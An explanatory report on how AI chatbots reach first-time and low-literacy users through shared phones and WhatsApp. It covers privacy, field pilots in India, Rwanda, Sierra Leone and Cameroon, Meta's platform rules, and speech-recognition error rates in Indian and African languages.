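# AI harms and safeguards for first-time internet users in low-literacy settings

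## First-time and low-literacy internet users

AI systems that answer questions now reach people with little schooling or internet experience, mostly through mobile phones. In a hypothetical case, a pregnant woman in a village in southern India, who never learned to read, borrows her husband's phone, which her children also play on. She opens a messaging app and records a voice note, as she already does to talk to her sister. In Telugu mixed with a few English words, she asks whether she should stop taking the iron tablets that make her vomit. The answer comes back as four paragraphs of text, and a nephew reads the first one aloud before the data runs out. Surveys and fieldwork describe similar cases of phone borrowing, spoken questions, help from younger people and scarce data.

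Inexperience and low literacy cause different difficulties, though discussions of new internet users often conflate them. A first-time user is someone in the early months of using the internet or an AI system, whatever their schooling. Inexperience mostly affects what the person thinks the system is, and a few months of use can correct this. Someone who has never seen a chatbot make a mistake has little reason to expect one, and may not know whether a reply comes from a doctor, a search engine or a machine that composes sentences.

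Low literacy means difficulty reading or writing a short everyday text in any language, and it does not go away as a person uses the internet more. People with low literacy speak and listen, or find somebody to read for them, so a written warning under an AI's answer may never reach them. Digital literacy is the ability to operate devices and apps and to judge what they show. A university graduate can lack it, and will then read the answer easily but be unable to recover a lost account, delete a conversation or tell a hospital's website from an advertisement.

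Someone who cannot read may still have years of experience online, because so much of the internet is video. *Internet in India 2024*, a survey report by India's internet industry association (IAMAI) and the market research firm Kantar, puts watching videos at 81% and searching at 19% among online activities in Indian languages.

### Population figures and their gaps

In 2024, 88% of the world's adults could read and write, up from 86% in 2015, according to UNESCO figures in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. The rate in sub-Saharan Africa was 69%. In both that region and Central and Southern Asia, 84 women can read for every 100 men who can. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* puts the number of adults and young people without basic literacy at 739 million, two-thirds of them women.

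Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) explains that these rates count adults as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about daily life. The rates do not show whether those adults could follow health instructions. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics, which compiles the data, also accepts people's own declarations of literacy in place of a test. The 739 million is therefore best read as a lower bound on the number of people who would struggle with four paragraphs about iron tablets.

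The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, about 200 million more than in 2025 (ITU, 2026). Two billion people remain offline. The share of people online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries.

The *State of Mobile Internet Connectivity* series from GSMA Intelligence, part of the mobile operators' association GSMA, gives a smaller number: 4.8 billion mobile internet users at the end of 2025, with 3.4 billion non-users. One reason for the difference is device ownership. GSMA (2025) describes the previous year's figure of 4.7 billion as people using mobile internet on their own device, which excludes a woman who goes online only on her husband's phone.

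Most people who don't use the internet live within range of a mobile signal. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) reports that non-users tend to be poorer, less educated, rural, disabled or female. In sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, women are about a quarter less likely than men to use mobile internet, according to TechTrendsKE's *810 Million Women Still Offline as Mobile Gender Gap Persists, GSMA Warns* (2026). Among people who know about mobile internet, the main obstacle is the price of a handset, followed by a lack of literacy and digital skills, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, which summarises the same survey. If these people come online, the typical new user will have less schooling than the typical current user.

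India has the most detailed figures on AI use. *India's internet user base tops 950 million* (Sangani, 2026) reports from the latest IAMAI-Kantar survey that the country had 958 million active internet users in 2025, and that 44% of them had used AI features. Both terms are broad. The survey's 2024 edition defines an active user as anyone who went online in the past month. The AI features include voice search, image search and photo filters as well as chatbots, so someone who has only put a filter on a selfie counts as having used AI.

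In the 2024 edition, 49% of respondents agreed that they struggle with AI tools (51% in rural areas, 45% in urban areas). Only 29% of rural respondents said that they distrust the answers of AI bots, against 48% of urban respondents. Rural respondents also agreed less often with most of the favourable statements about AI, so the gap may only mean that fewer of them had formed an opinion, not that they trust AI more. IAMAI and Kantar put users of voice commands at 140 million, or 15% of internet users, but round this up to one in five in the heading. They break down users by age, sex, social class and place, but not by literacy.

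Data on digital skills are even scarcer. Only about 50 countries supply comparable figures, according to the UN Statistics Division, and the median share of people online in those countries is 92%. In these well-connected countries, 57% of internet users have at least basic safety skills. No such figure exists for most of the places where first-time users now live.

### Shared phones, helpers and prepaid data

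Sharing a phone is common, and in India it grew as the internet spread. According to IAMAI and Kantar, the proportion of Indian internet users who go online through someone else's phone rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2024, when it was 24% in rural areas. Of the people who shared phones this way, 59% were female and two-thirds were under 19.

*Your Protection is in Your Hands Only* (Umbach, Singh and Walker, 2023) is about how people manage a shared phone. The three Google researchers had a research firm interview 120 people by video call between December 2021 and February 2022, with 24 each in the Philippines, Brazil, India, Egypt and Nigeria. Nearly half had three years of internet experience or less. The proportion who shared a device ranged from 25% in the Philippines and Nigeria to 71% in Egypt. These figures are not estimates of how common sharing is, because the recruiters had aimed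 for at least a quarter of participants in each country to be device sharers.

The interviewees feared strangers and thieves far more than relatives. Partners often had free access to each other's phones. One Brazilian woman had registered her husband's fingerprint on her phone, though she didn't use the feature herself. People were more selective with siblings and friends. An Indian man left Facebook open to his younger siblings but put a password on WhatsApp, and an Egyptian man held on to his phone while friends looked at it. Children caused accidents, such as when a nephew posted a private WhatsApp story. One mother told her daughter to play only with the internet off, in case a message arrived. Few people knew about guest mode, which is designed for sharing a device. Umbach and colleagues attribute this mismatch to product design that assumes each device has one adult user. They cite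 an earlier study of 99 US households in which nobody reported this kind of shared use.

These interviews ended nine months before ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover chatbots. Their findings can reasonably be extended to chatbots, though. A chatbot's record of a question about contraception or a violent husband would be at least as revealing as the photos and messages that participants took care to lock. If a household shares an assistant that adapts its replies to earlier conversations, each member's questions will also shape the replies the others get. All 120 participants had at least a high-school education and used a smartphone, advantages that many people who share devices lack. People who cannot read an app's settings have fewer ways to lock their photos, messages or chats.

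People get help with the phone from much the same circle. Older interviewees turned to younger relatives, cybercafé staff or the IT department at work, and one Brazilian father asked his ten-year-old son. When someone else types the question, the person asking has to reveal it to that helper, who chooses the words and the language and decides how much of the answer to read aloud. The system receives a message that may look as if a confident, educated user wrote it.

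Cost also limits how much people can use AI chatbots. Users on prepaid plans buy data in advance, often in small amounts, and lose their connection when it runs out. ITU reports that mobile subscriptions in low-income countries use an average of 3.4 gigabytes a month, about a sixth of the figure in high-income countries. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target. Users pay these prices for the data they need to ask a follow-up question or check a second source. Coverage maps also overstate the quality of internet access. Moola's *Rural India Is Ready For AI, But Is AI?* cites a 2025 survey in rural Assam in which 75% of households had mobile service, 19% had working internet access and 9% were satisfied with its quality.

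### A workshop in Telangana and ten village reporters

Moola's own study is one of the few based on watching people use a chatbot for the first time. It comes from Video Volunteers, an organisation that trains villagers as video reporters, and a member of the organisation's board funded the study. Participants used ChatGPT, but the report does not give the model version or the date of the fieldwork, though it cites telecom statistics from December 2025.

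The first-time users were 37 students at a state residential college for young women from tribal and other marginalised communities in Mahabubabad district, Telangana. Most were the first in their families to attend college, and their annual household incomes were at most about 100,000 rupees. The college restricts mobile phones. Only a handful of the students had heard of ChatGPT, and none had used it alone. On the questionnaire, some said they knew AI but meant Google or YouTube, and others repeated the facilitators' examples. Surveys that ask people whether they use AI presumably get similar answers. Several students had forgotten their email passwords, which made even logging in difficult.

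On the first day, groups of three to five students shared a computer, so not everyone typed. They first asked for essays and textbook definitions, then moved on to careers. On the second day, facilitators gave them a model prompt about scholarships, which the students adapted with their own course, caste category and college. When they chose their own questions, they asked about polycystic ovaries, diet for "low blood", domestic violence law, pesticides and government jobs. They might have hesitated to raise some of these topics with a person. One student called ChatGPT "even better than Google".

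The other participants were ten of the organisation's reporters and mentors in six states. The researchers interviewed each of them by phone for about 20 minutes. Nine used AI regularly, and the tenth rarely did because of problems with literacy, confidence or access. The interviewees used it to draft scripts, look up government schemes and write letters to village councils, work that villagers often pay middlemen to do. One mentor had used it to produce a police complaint with the relevant legal sections. They said they checked what ChatGPT told them. Most preferred to type in Hindi and used voice sparingly, because it was inaccurate and handled dialect badly.

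That preference matters a lot for people who cannot read. The reporters could avoid speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text, because they had an alternative, but the woman with the iron tablets has none.

Moola concludes that marginalised communities do not need prolonged hand-holding before they can use AI meaningfully. The workshop supports the narrower claim that young women who could already read, with facilitators and working computers, learned within two days to ask AI questions about their own lives. It is also good evidence that they were interested in using AI and that health questions come up quickly. The study did not check whether the answers were right or whether the students would have noticed a wrong one. Over-reliance, the acceptance of a wrong AI answer, is the greater danger once people ask about medicines.

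### The user that safety tests assume

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and available in India, run on large language models. A large language model (a "model" from here on) is an AI system trained on a vast amount of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. It composes each reply rather than looking up a stored one, although some products add a web search, so fluent wording is not evidence that the content is correct.

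After this general training, developers give the model safety training. They show it harmful requests paired with suitable replies, or reward the replies that human or automatic raters prefer, until it tends to decline such requests or handle them with care. A reply that declines to answer is called a refusal.

Researchers check whether the training worked by using a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for scoring the replies. They send each question to the model, and a person or a second model marks the reply as harmful or acceptable. The result is a percentage that can be compared across models. Some benchmarks also count refusals of harmless questions. A test has to hold something constant, and short written questions are easy to repeat. But this format implies a particular kind of user, even when nobody has described one.

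- The user writes English. Common benchmarks consist of typed, well-formed questions, in English or in translation from it. Many first-time users speak a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech to train and test on, however many people speak it. They also mix languages within a sentence, and speech recognition can garble the question before the model receives it.

- The user reads warnings. A reply that gives risky advice and then recommends a doctor may pass as acceptable. If the nephew stops after the first paragraph, the listener gets the advice without the recommendation.

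- The user owns the phone and is alone with it. Test conversations usually start from a blank page and involve one person. The privacy interviews describe phones that pass between spouses, siblings and children, where a safe reply to one person may be a dangerous thing for another to find.

- The user can check elsewhere. A benchmark that scores only harmful content gives full marks to a refusal, which costs little if the person can open another website or ring a clinic. Someone with no data left, who cannot read the website and lives far from the clinic, has only the reply, or the lack of one, to act on.

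## AI chatbots inside messaging apps

The woman with the iron tablets could put her question to two kinds of chatbot on WhatsApp. One is Meta AI, the assistant that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, runs inside the app. The other is a chatbot run by a charity, clinic or company, which appears in her list of contacts like any other number. A chat with either kind looks like her chat with her sister, but it is less private.

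When two people message each other on WhatsApp, end-to-end encryption scrambles each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. A chatbot has to process the unscrambled message to answer it, so messages sent to a chatbot are unscrambled on a computer that belongs to someone else.

### The path of a message

A voice note to a charity's chatbot typically goes through six steps.

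1. The charity opens a business account with WhatsApp and connects its own software to it. Many charities hire a specialist firm for this, such as Turn.io, and the firm's systems then handle the messages too.

2. The user's phone encrypts the voice note and sends it to Cloud API, the Meta service that links businesses to WhatsApp. Cloud API decrypts it and forwards it to the charity. According to Meta's *Data Privacy & Security*, Meta manages the encryption keys, keeps messages for at most 30 days and processes them on the charity's behalf. WhatsApp does not count such chats as end-to-end encrypted. It puts a blue notice in the chat to tell people so, which is no help to someone who cannot read.

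3. The charity's server stores the message, and its staff can read it there. Meta's 30-day limit does not cover this copy. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, analysed 17 months of questions from a chatbot in Sierra Leone, which had logged each one with the time, the reply and a pseudonym for the user.

4. Speech recognition turns the voice note into text, not always correctly. If another company supplies the software, that company receives a recording of the woman's voice.

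5. The server sends the text to the company that runs the model, along with the earlier conversation and a system message, which is a set of standing instructions from the charity. The Sierra Leone chatbot used OpenAI. WhatsApp's terms forbid the charity to let anyone train AI on these messages, even in anonymous form, unless the resulting model is only for the charity's own use, as PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026) explains.

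6. The reply travels back through the charity's server and Cloud API, which encrypts it for the last stretch. It then stays in the chat, where the next person to borrow the phone may find it.

Messages to Meta AI take a shorter path because Meta runs the app, the servers and the model. WhatsApp says that Meta receives whatever people send to the assistant. It advises people to send only what they are comfortable with the assistant remembering. Meta may also use people's questions to the assistant to train its AI, according to *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does*, an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

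In May 2026 Meta launched a more private option, Incognito Chat. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises that even it cannot read these conversations and that it does not save them. *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the mode was text-only at launch. People who depend on voice notes therefore could not use it.

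Neither kind of chatbot is clearly more private. A question to Meta AI stays with one very large company, which may learn from it. A question to a charity's chatbot passes through several organisations, and some of the people who can read it may know who the woman is, though they can also phone her if she is in danger.

### GiveDirectly's pilot in Rwanda

GiveDirectly is a charity that gives people in poverty cash to spend as they choose. In rural Rwanda, it added a chatbot to its usual one-off payment of about $1,000. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT inside WhatsApp and took questions on any subject, whereas many charities' chatbots cover only one, such as farming. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) counts 21,169 messages, voice notes, photos and menu taps from 832 recipients between November 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 25 per person.

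GiveDirectly also posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, which gives 832 as the number of people offered the chatbot. It would be remarkable if everyone offered the chatbot had used it, so more likely 832 is the number who wrote in and the uptake rate is unknown.

Many of the recipients were probably close to first-time users. GiveDirectly told a commenter that the recipients' digital literacy was fairly low and that many had no smartphone before the pilot. This is hard to reconcile with its description of WhatsApp as a platform most of them already used, unless they had used it on other people's phones.

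GiveDirectly expected questions about its programme, spending the money and small businesses. People did ask when the payment would come and which business brings quick profits, but they soon moved on to other subjects. One person wrote about conflicts with a spouse, another asked why a child coughed at night, and a third wanted to know how many neighbours to be cautious about. Somebody asked the chatbot, "Who are you that you answer me?" The charity published a selection of these questions but no count by topic, so the share that concerned health or violence is unknown.

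The report's title comes from a recipient in a focus group, who said that "the robots work at night". People wrote to the chatbot late in the evening, when the children were asleep and offices had closed, but also during the working day. The chart of use by hour highlights 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. GiveDirectly believes people confided in the chatbot partly because it was not human. In a close-knit village, asking a neighbour a question can lead to gossip or criticism.

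The chatbot was inconsistent in Kinyarwanda, the language most Rwandans speak. Its voice features were slow and unreliable, even though voice notes are the main way people with low literacy can use it. It also had much better information about the capital, Kigali, than about villages, so its answers about markets and services were least useful in the most rural places. GiveDirectly gives no error rates for these problems and no examples of wrong answers.

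NickLaing, one of the forum readers who objected, found it "weird" that staff read the messages, and doubted how far people with little education could truly consent when the same organisation was giving them cash. GiveDirectly replied that it asks for consent at enrolment, anonymises the data for analysis, and tells recipients that using the chatbot has no effect on their payments. In its own report, the charity acknowledges a tension between reading the messages and offering a chatbot that people value for feeling private. Anonymising the data protects privacy only partly, because call-centre staff also monitor the conversations for signs of danger and can contact the person directly, which means they must be able to identify who wrote.

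NickLaing also asked what happens when somebody writes about self-harm. The chatbot gives no advice on self-harm, abuse or other dangerous topics. It asks the person to phone the call centre, and the system flags the message to staff there. This design is sensible if staff answer the calls. GiveDirectly does not report the call centre's hours, the number of flagged messages or how long staff take to respond, all of which affect whether a person who writes at 9 p.m. gets timely help.

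Such safeguards do not catch ordinary bad advice. NickLaing asked another model, Claude Sonnet, the question about quick profits, and it suggested poultry farming. A family that followed this advice could lose its money in a village without treatment for sick birds or protection from theft. GiveDirectly replied that it had tested questions of this type and that the chatbot refers any that raise concerns to the call centre. It did not say what the chatbot tells someone who has just received $1,000 and wants to invest it.

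Another commenter, David T., asked whether recipients would rather have the cash than a better chatbot and suggested that a few human agents in Kigali might cost surprisingly little. GiveDirectly replied that feedback had been very positive and that wider use would add little cost.

GiveDirectly says this phase of the pilot measured uptake and usability, not whether the chatbot helped or harmed anyone. Its report features a farmer, Latifah, whose profits rose from $5 to $30 a week, but the figures are self-reported and she had also put $300 into her farm. The charity is now comparing system instructions for the chatbot. It then plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot, and will not expand the service unless economic outcomes improve. That trial could show whether the advice raises incomes, but it would probably not detect harms such as a child becoming sicker because a parent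 followed a wrong answer about a cough.

### Teachers in Sierra Leone and Cameroon

The Sierra Leone study does compare a chatbot with an alternative, though its users had much more schooling than most of GiveDirectly's recipients probably had. Björkegren and colleagues examined 40,350 questions that 469 teachers and principals sent to theTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot that answered only questions about education and only in English. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. The teachers had one to several hours of training. The researchers left out 60 people who asked nothing after the training day.

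The median teacher sent the chatbot about three questions a month, and the share of teachers active in a given month fell from 70% at the start to roughly 25% by the seventeenth month. Teachers still used it more than web search, which only a quarter of those surveyed used for their teaching at least once a month. In the same survey, 40% said they had lent their phones to other teachers to let them use the chatbot.

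To compare web search with AI answers, the researchers entered a random sample of the teachers' questions into the local version of Google and loaded the top five results as a phone would. Only 2% of the results came from Sierra Leonean websites. The average page used 2,499 kilobytes of data, about 3,000 times as much as the average AI answer, which used 0.8 kilobytes. At local prices, loading a thousand web pages cost $2.41. A thousand AI answers cost $0.30 in 2024, down from $30.70 in early 2022.

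The gap is even wider for the teacher, because the operator pays to run the model, which accounts for nearly all of the 30 cents. The teacher's data for a thousand answers costs less than a tenth of a cent. This explains much of a chatbot's appeal to people on prepaid plans. These figures are for text, and audio takes more data, so someone who needs spoken replies would save less.

The researchers also had 25 teachers from around the world rate the answers without knowing where they came from. Each rater saw ten questions, each with either the AI's answer or the main text of one search result. On a five-point scale, the AI's answers scored 1.23 points higher than the search results for relevance and 1.12 points higher for helpfulness. The raters thought 10% of the AI's answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the search results.

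Teachers made these judgements, and nobody checked the answers against a reference. The comparison also favours the chatbot somewhat, because people who search can look at several pages. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the top five search results contained most of the ideas in the AI's answer. Most questions were about basic facts or concepts, which the model handled well. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can be cheaper and more relevant than the web for English-speaking teachers, but it is weak evidence about how chatbots handle medical questions in Telugu or Kinyarwanda.

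*Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller pilot with 47 primary school teachers in Bertoua, Cameroon, in September 2025. For one week, the teachers took short lessons on WhatsApp for about half an hour a day. Staff at a partner charity had used AI to help prepare the lessons, but the chatbot followed a script and could not answer open questions. Teachers rated it slightly more usable than an online form (7.82 against 7.33) and about as easy to learn. Weak networks and data costs interrupted the lessons, and some French speakers struggled with the English content.

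### Meta's control over rival assistants

The Cameroon study also shows how much the choice of assistant depends on the messaging app. Of 48 teachers surveyed, 30 named Meta AI as their main AI tool and eight named ChatGPT. One teacher explained that Meta AI is "already there...you just enter and type your question".

Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could also message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Meta changed this by revising its business platform terms in October 2025, with effect from 15 January 2026. The terms bar AI providers from the platform when AI is "the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. They also let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" who counts as an AI provider, as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Meta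 discreetly revises policy to block rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp*.

Meta mainly argues that it built the platform for customer support and updates. A spokesperson said general-purpose chatbots sent far more messages than its systems were ready for and needed a different kind of support. PPC Land also points to a financial motive, since Meta had no way to charge for chatbot traffic while it was trying to make business messaging a major source of revenue. Italy's competition authority warned that people who get used to Meta AI may never switch, and that shutting rivals out could permanently damage competition.

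The European Commission took up this argument. On 9 June 2026, it ordered Meta to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp within five working days, free of charge and on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had let them back in for a fee in March, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. The order is provisional and lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal and objected that some of the world's largest companies, including OpenAI, would get a paid product for free (Stan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*, 2026).

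Outside Europe, whether people can use a rival AI assistant inside WhatsApp depends on the country code of their phone number. Meta allows rival assistants only where the law obliges it to. In October 2026, Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* listed the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Türkiye and Brazil, where Meta charges the rivals for each message. India, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Cameroon are not on the list. Meta AI is therefore the only general-purpose assistant that the terms permit inside WhatsApp for Indian users. They can still use ChatGPT's own app or website, but that takes an extra download or login, and forgotten passwords had already delayed several of the students in Telangana.

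Meta is enforcing the rule. On 4 December 2026 it gave Twin, a Paris start-up with a personal assistant on WhatsApp, until 4 January 2027 to stop sending ordinary replies outside the EEA, Türkiye and Brazil. In *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp*, Faisal (2026) bases this account on an email that Twin's chief executive, Hugo Mercier, published. Mercier accused Meta of being afraid to compete. Meta had not commented publicly when Faisal wrote.

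The Commission's case is about competition, not the safety of the answers, but it still matters for safety. Where WhatsApp carries only one general assistant, any weakness that assistant has in a local language affects everyone who relies on the app, and they cannot ask another assistant there.

### Rules and fees for charity chatbots

Single-purpose charity chatbots appear to be allowed on WhatsApp. The ban applies to providers that offer AI as the main product, while a maternal health line or a teaching aid uses AI to deliver another service. Meta has said the ban does not cover organisations that use AI for customer service, and Storyboard18's *Meta bans third-party AI chatbots like ChatGPT and Perplexity from WhatsApp* lists healthcare providers among them. The WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy of September 2026 permits automated replies within 24 hours of a user's last message. It forbids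 health information only where local regulations prohibit sending it through such a system. Neither the ban nor the policy mentions charities by name, so I have inferred from the general rules that their chatbots are allowed.

GiveDirectly's chatbot is a harder case because it answered questions about anything. It kept running for more than three months after the ban took effect, which suggests that Meta either accepted it or didn't notice. A charity in this position depends on how Meta interprets the word "primary".

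The messaging policy also requires a "prompt, clear, and direct" route from the automated replies to other help. A phone number or a transfer to a human agent meets this requirement, but so does an email address or a web form. A chatbot can therefore comply with the policy without offering a route that a person who cannot read can use.

Since 1 October 2026, charities have also had to pay for their chatbots' replies on WhatsApp. Meta charges businesses for each message it delivers to a user, but not for messages that users send, according to its *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*. The first 1,000 replies a month from each business number are free, according to Gupshup's *October 2026*. GiveDirectly's pilot received about 3,500 messages and taps a month, so if the chatbot had replied once to each, the free allowance would have covered less than a third of its replies.

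ICTworks' *Meta wants to charge for WhatsApp messages* collected cost estimates before Meta announced the free allowance. A South African service on sexuality and mental health with 10,000 monthly users expected to pay an extra $4,560 a month, while an Indian organisation was unconcerned because its costs per person would stay tiny. The article's author, chatbot designer Isabelle Amazon-Brown, worries most about conversations in which someone slowly works up to disclosing abuse or a miscarriage, which charities now have a financial reason to keep short.

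## Spoken questions and answers: where errors enter

The woman with the iron tablets speaks her question and needs to hear the answer. Most services that can do this process her words in four stages, and each stage uses only the output of the one before it. If speech recognition drops the word for vomiting, the model receives a question about whether to stop taking iron, with no sign that anything is missing.

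| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Her voice and the sounds around her | An audio file | Noise, a distant microphone, a recording cut short |
| Speech recognition | The audio file | Text | Dialect, names, numbers, silence, code-mixing (two or more languages in one message) |
| Model | The text and any earlier conversation | A written reply | A wrong transcript, weak command of the language |
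| Speech synthesis | The written reply | A spoken reply | Speech that is too fast, an unfamiliar accent, foreign words, abbreviations |

*Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (Shashidhara, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 students at four low-fee schools in Delhi practised English with a chatbot on tablets for six days. The students held down a button to talk. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the speech, GPT-4o mini wrote a reply, a filter checked it and Google's software read it aloud. The researchers' main recommendations include letting students record with a single tap and making the synthetic voice easier for non-native listeners to understand.

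### Word error rate and its blind spot

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate (WER). They compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). They then divide by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower rate is better. The rate can exceed 100%, because software can insert any number of words that nobody said.

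The formula gives every word the same weight. Suppose a health worker says "do not give the child this medicine" and the software drops "not". That is one deletion in seven words, a WER of 14%, which would be a good score in most of the languages discussed below. But in the transcript, the instruction to the parent is now to give the medicine. Dropping "the" would produce the same score and do no harm.

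*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well word error rate (WER) identifies dangerous transcription errors in medicine. Two clinicians compared correct and automatic transcripts of 298 things patients had said in English, in calls after cataract surgery and in mock consultations with a family doctor. They judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER separated the harmless errors from the dangerous ones only weakly, and so did scores designed to compare meaning. The clinicians' first judgements matched in 79% of cases, so danger is partly a matter of opinion. A model tuned for the task agreed with the clinicians' final labels in 90% of 50 test cases, which suggests a better measure is possible, at least in English.

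### Indian languages

WER can also make software look worse than it is, because words in many Indian languages, especially those borrowed from English, can have several accepted spellings. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) therefore counted any valid spelling as correct. They tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted conversation in 15 languages, from 36,691 speakers. The table gives the WER of three systems, from Google, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam.

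| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 6.0% | 33.9% |
| Bengali | 6.1% | 8.5% | 44.9% |
| Tamil | 14.2% | 15.7% | 64.2% |
| Telugu | 18.2% | 21.9% | 69.3% |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9% | 18.4% | 49.0% |
| Maithili | 24.8% | 25.6% | 60.4% |

Speech-recognition software can get roughly one word in five wrong for a Telugu speaker, or two in three, depending on which product a charity chooses. Error rates also vary by place. District averages ran from about 4% to 44%, with the lowest rates in cities and the Hindi-speaking north and high ones in Kerala, interior Karnataka and northern Bihar. For Chhattisgarhi speakers who had moved to Tamil Nadu, the rates were 55% to 65%. Short recordings produced more errors than long ones. Amazon's error rate was 19% for utterances under two seconds and 10% for those over five seconds, which is a problem for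 any service that asks yes-or-no questions, because the answers are so short.

The systems made slightly fewer errors with women's speech than with men's, and income made little difference. But all the speakers had been able to join an online recording platform and pass a screening task, and the researchers discarded the worst audio. Bhogale and colleagues do not report errors by schooling.

*Recognizing Every Voice* (Joshi, George and colleagues, 2025) studied people closer to the users this report covers. The researchers recorded Bhojpuri-speaking rural women in Uttar Pradesh, some with little or no formal education, talking about health, farming, money and government schemes. A model trained on existing Bhojpuri recordings had a word error rate of 33.8% on speech from 51 of these women. The researchers used about half a minute of speech from each of 100 other women to generate artificial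 training speech in their voices. Training with this and extra Hindi data lowered the rate to 29.1%, still about twice the 15% they cite for Hindi. A coordinator helped each woman record, and checkers rejected unclear clips, so someone alone with a borrowed phone may well get worse results.

Only one of these studies measures the effect of education directly. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) used 162 recordings of interviews at a psychiatric hospital, made on ordinary phones in busy wards and clinics. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a word error rate of 14% in Indian English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. With Sarvam's software, the rate was 43% for patients without a degree and 38% for graduates. Some of that gap comes from language, because graduates were concentrated among the English speakers. The gap was about two points within Hindi and five within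 Kannada, while in English the error rate was slightly higher for graduates. Sarvam's software also made more errors with patients than with doctors (57% against 50%), perhaps because patients speak in fragments and use local words.

The kind of error can matter more than the total. In the Kannada interviews, most errors by Google's speech-to-text software were deletions. It left out a median of 84% of the words spoken, a gap that is easy to notice. Sarvam's software more often inserted words, which are harder to spot.

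Error rates from one test are a poor guide to those in another. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) tested speech about farming. The lowest error rates were 16% for Hindi and 33% for Telugu, far above those in the table. Sarvam's software had an error rate of 47% for Telugu, although software versions and scoring may differ between the two studies. A service that answers farmers or pregnant women therefore needs to be tested on recordings of its own users.

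### African languages

In *AfriVox-v2*, Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026) tested five systems on unscripted speech. The best, Sahara-v2, had an average error rate of 24% across 14 languages, with 7% for Swahili and Kinyarwanda, 27% for Yoruba, 29% for Igbo and 35% for Fulani. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 32% and reached 73% for Fulani. Sahara-v2 comes from Intron Health, where all three researchers work. They also used their best-performing model to find suspect recordings, which they checked by ear and sometimes removed. This could favour that model.

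The researchers suspect that some error rates are low because the models were trained on similar recordings. That would help explain why Kinyarwanda does so well here when GiveDirectly found voice features unreliable in rural Rwanda. Even with Sahara-v2, the WER was 20% for sentences containing numbers and 23% for sentences containing names. These rates cover the whole sentence, so they do not show how often the number itself was wrong, which a service handling doses or phone numbers would need to know.

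Systems that anyone can download do less well. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 of them on 39 African languages, and the best had a median WER of 32% to 35%. Clean recordings can make such systems look more accurate than they are. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) describes software for Hausa and Fongbe, a language spoken in Benin. Twelve hours of training speech were enough for a WER of 9.5% on curated recordings. But when people rated transcripts of YouTube audio out of 100, the average was 57 for Hausa and 37 for Fongbe.

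### Words that nobody said

Some speech recognition software writes sentences when there is no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. The problem is much rarer in recordings of speech. The same paper cites Koenecke and colleagues (2024), who found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions. Roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading.

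Speech recognition software is more likely to add words nobody said when the speaker pauses for a long time. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points to people with aphasia, a language disorder that causes such pauses. First-time users who press record and then think about what to say could face the same risk, though these studies did not test them. The paper argues that a plausible sentence added during silence is worse than an error message, because no later stage can recognise it as false. An error message would at least prompt the user to record her question again.

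### Why stage accuracies do not simply multiply

Suppose speech recognition preserves the meaning of 85% of questions, the model answers 90% of those correctly, and listeners understand 90% of the spoken replies. If failures at each stage are independent, the chance that all three work is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 69%. About three questions in ten would not get a correct answer that the user understands, even though no stage fails more than 15% of the time.

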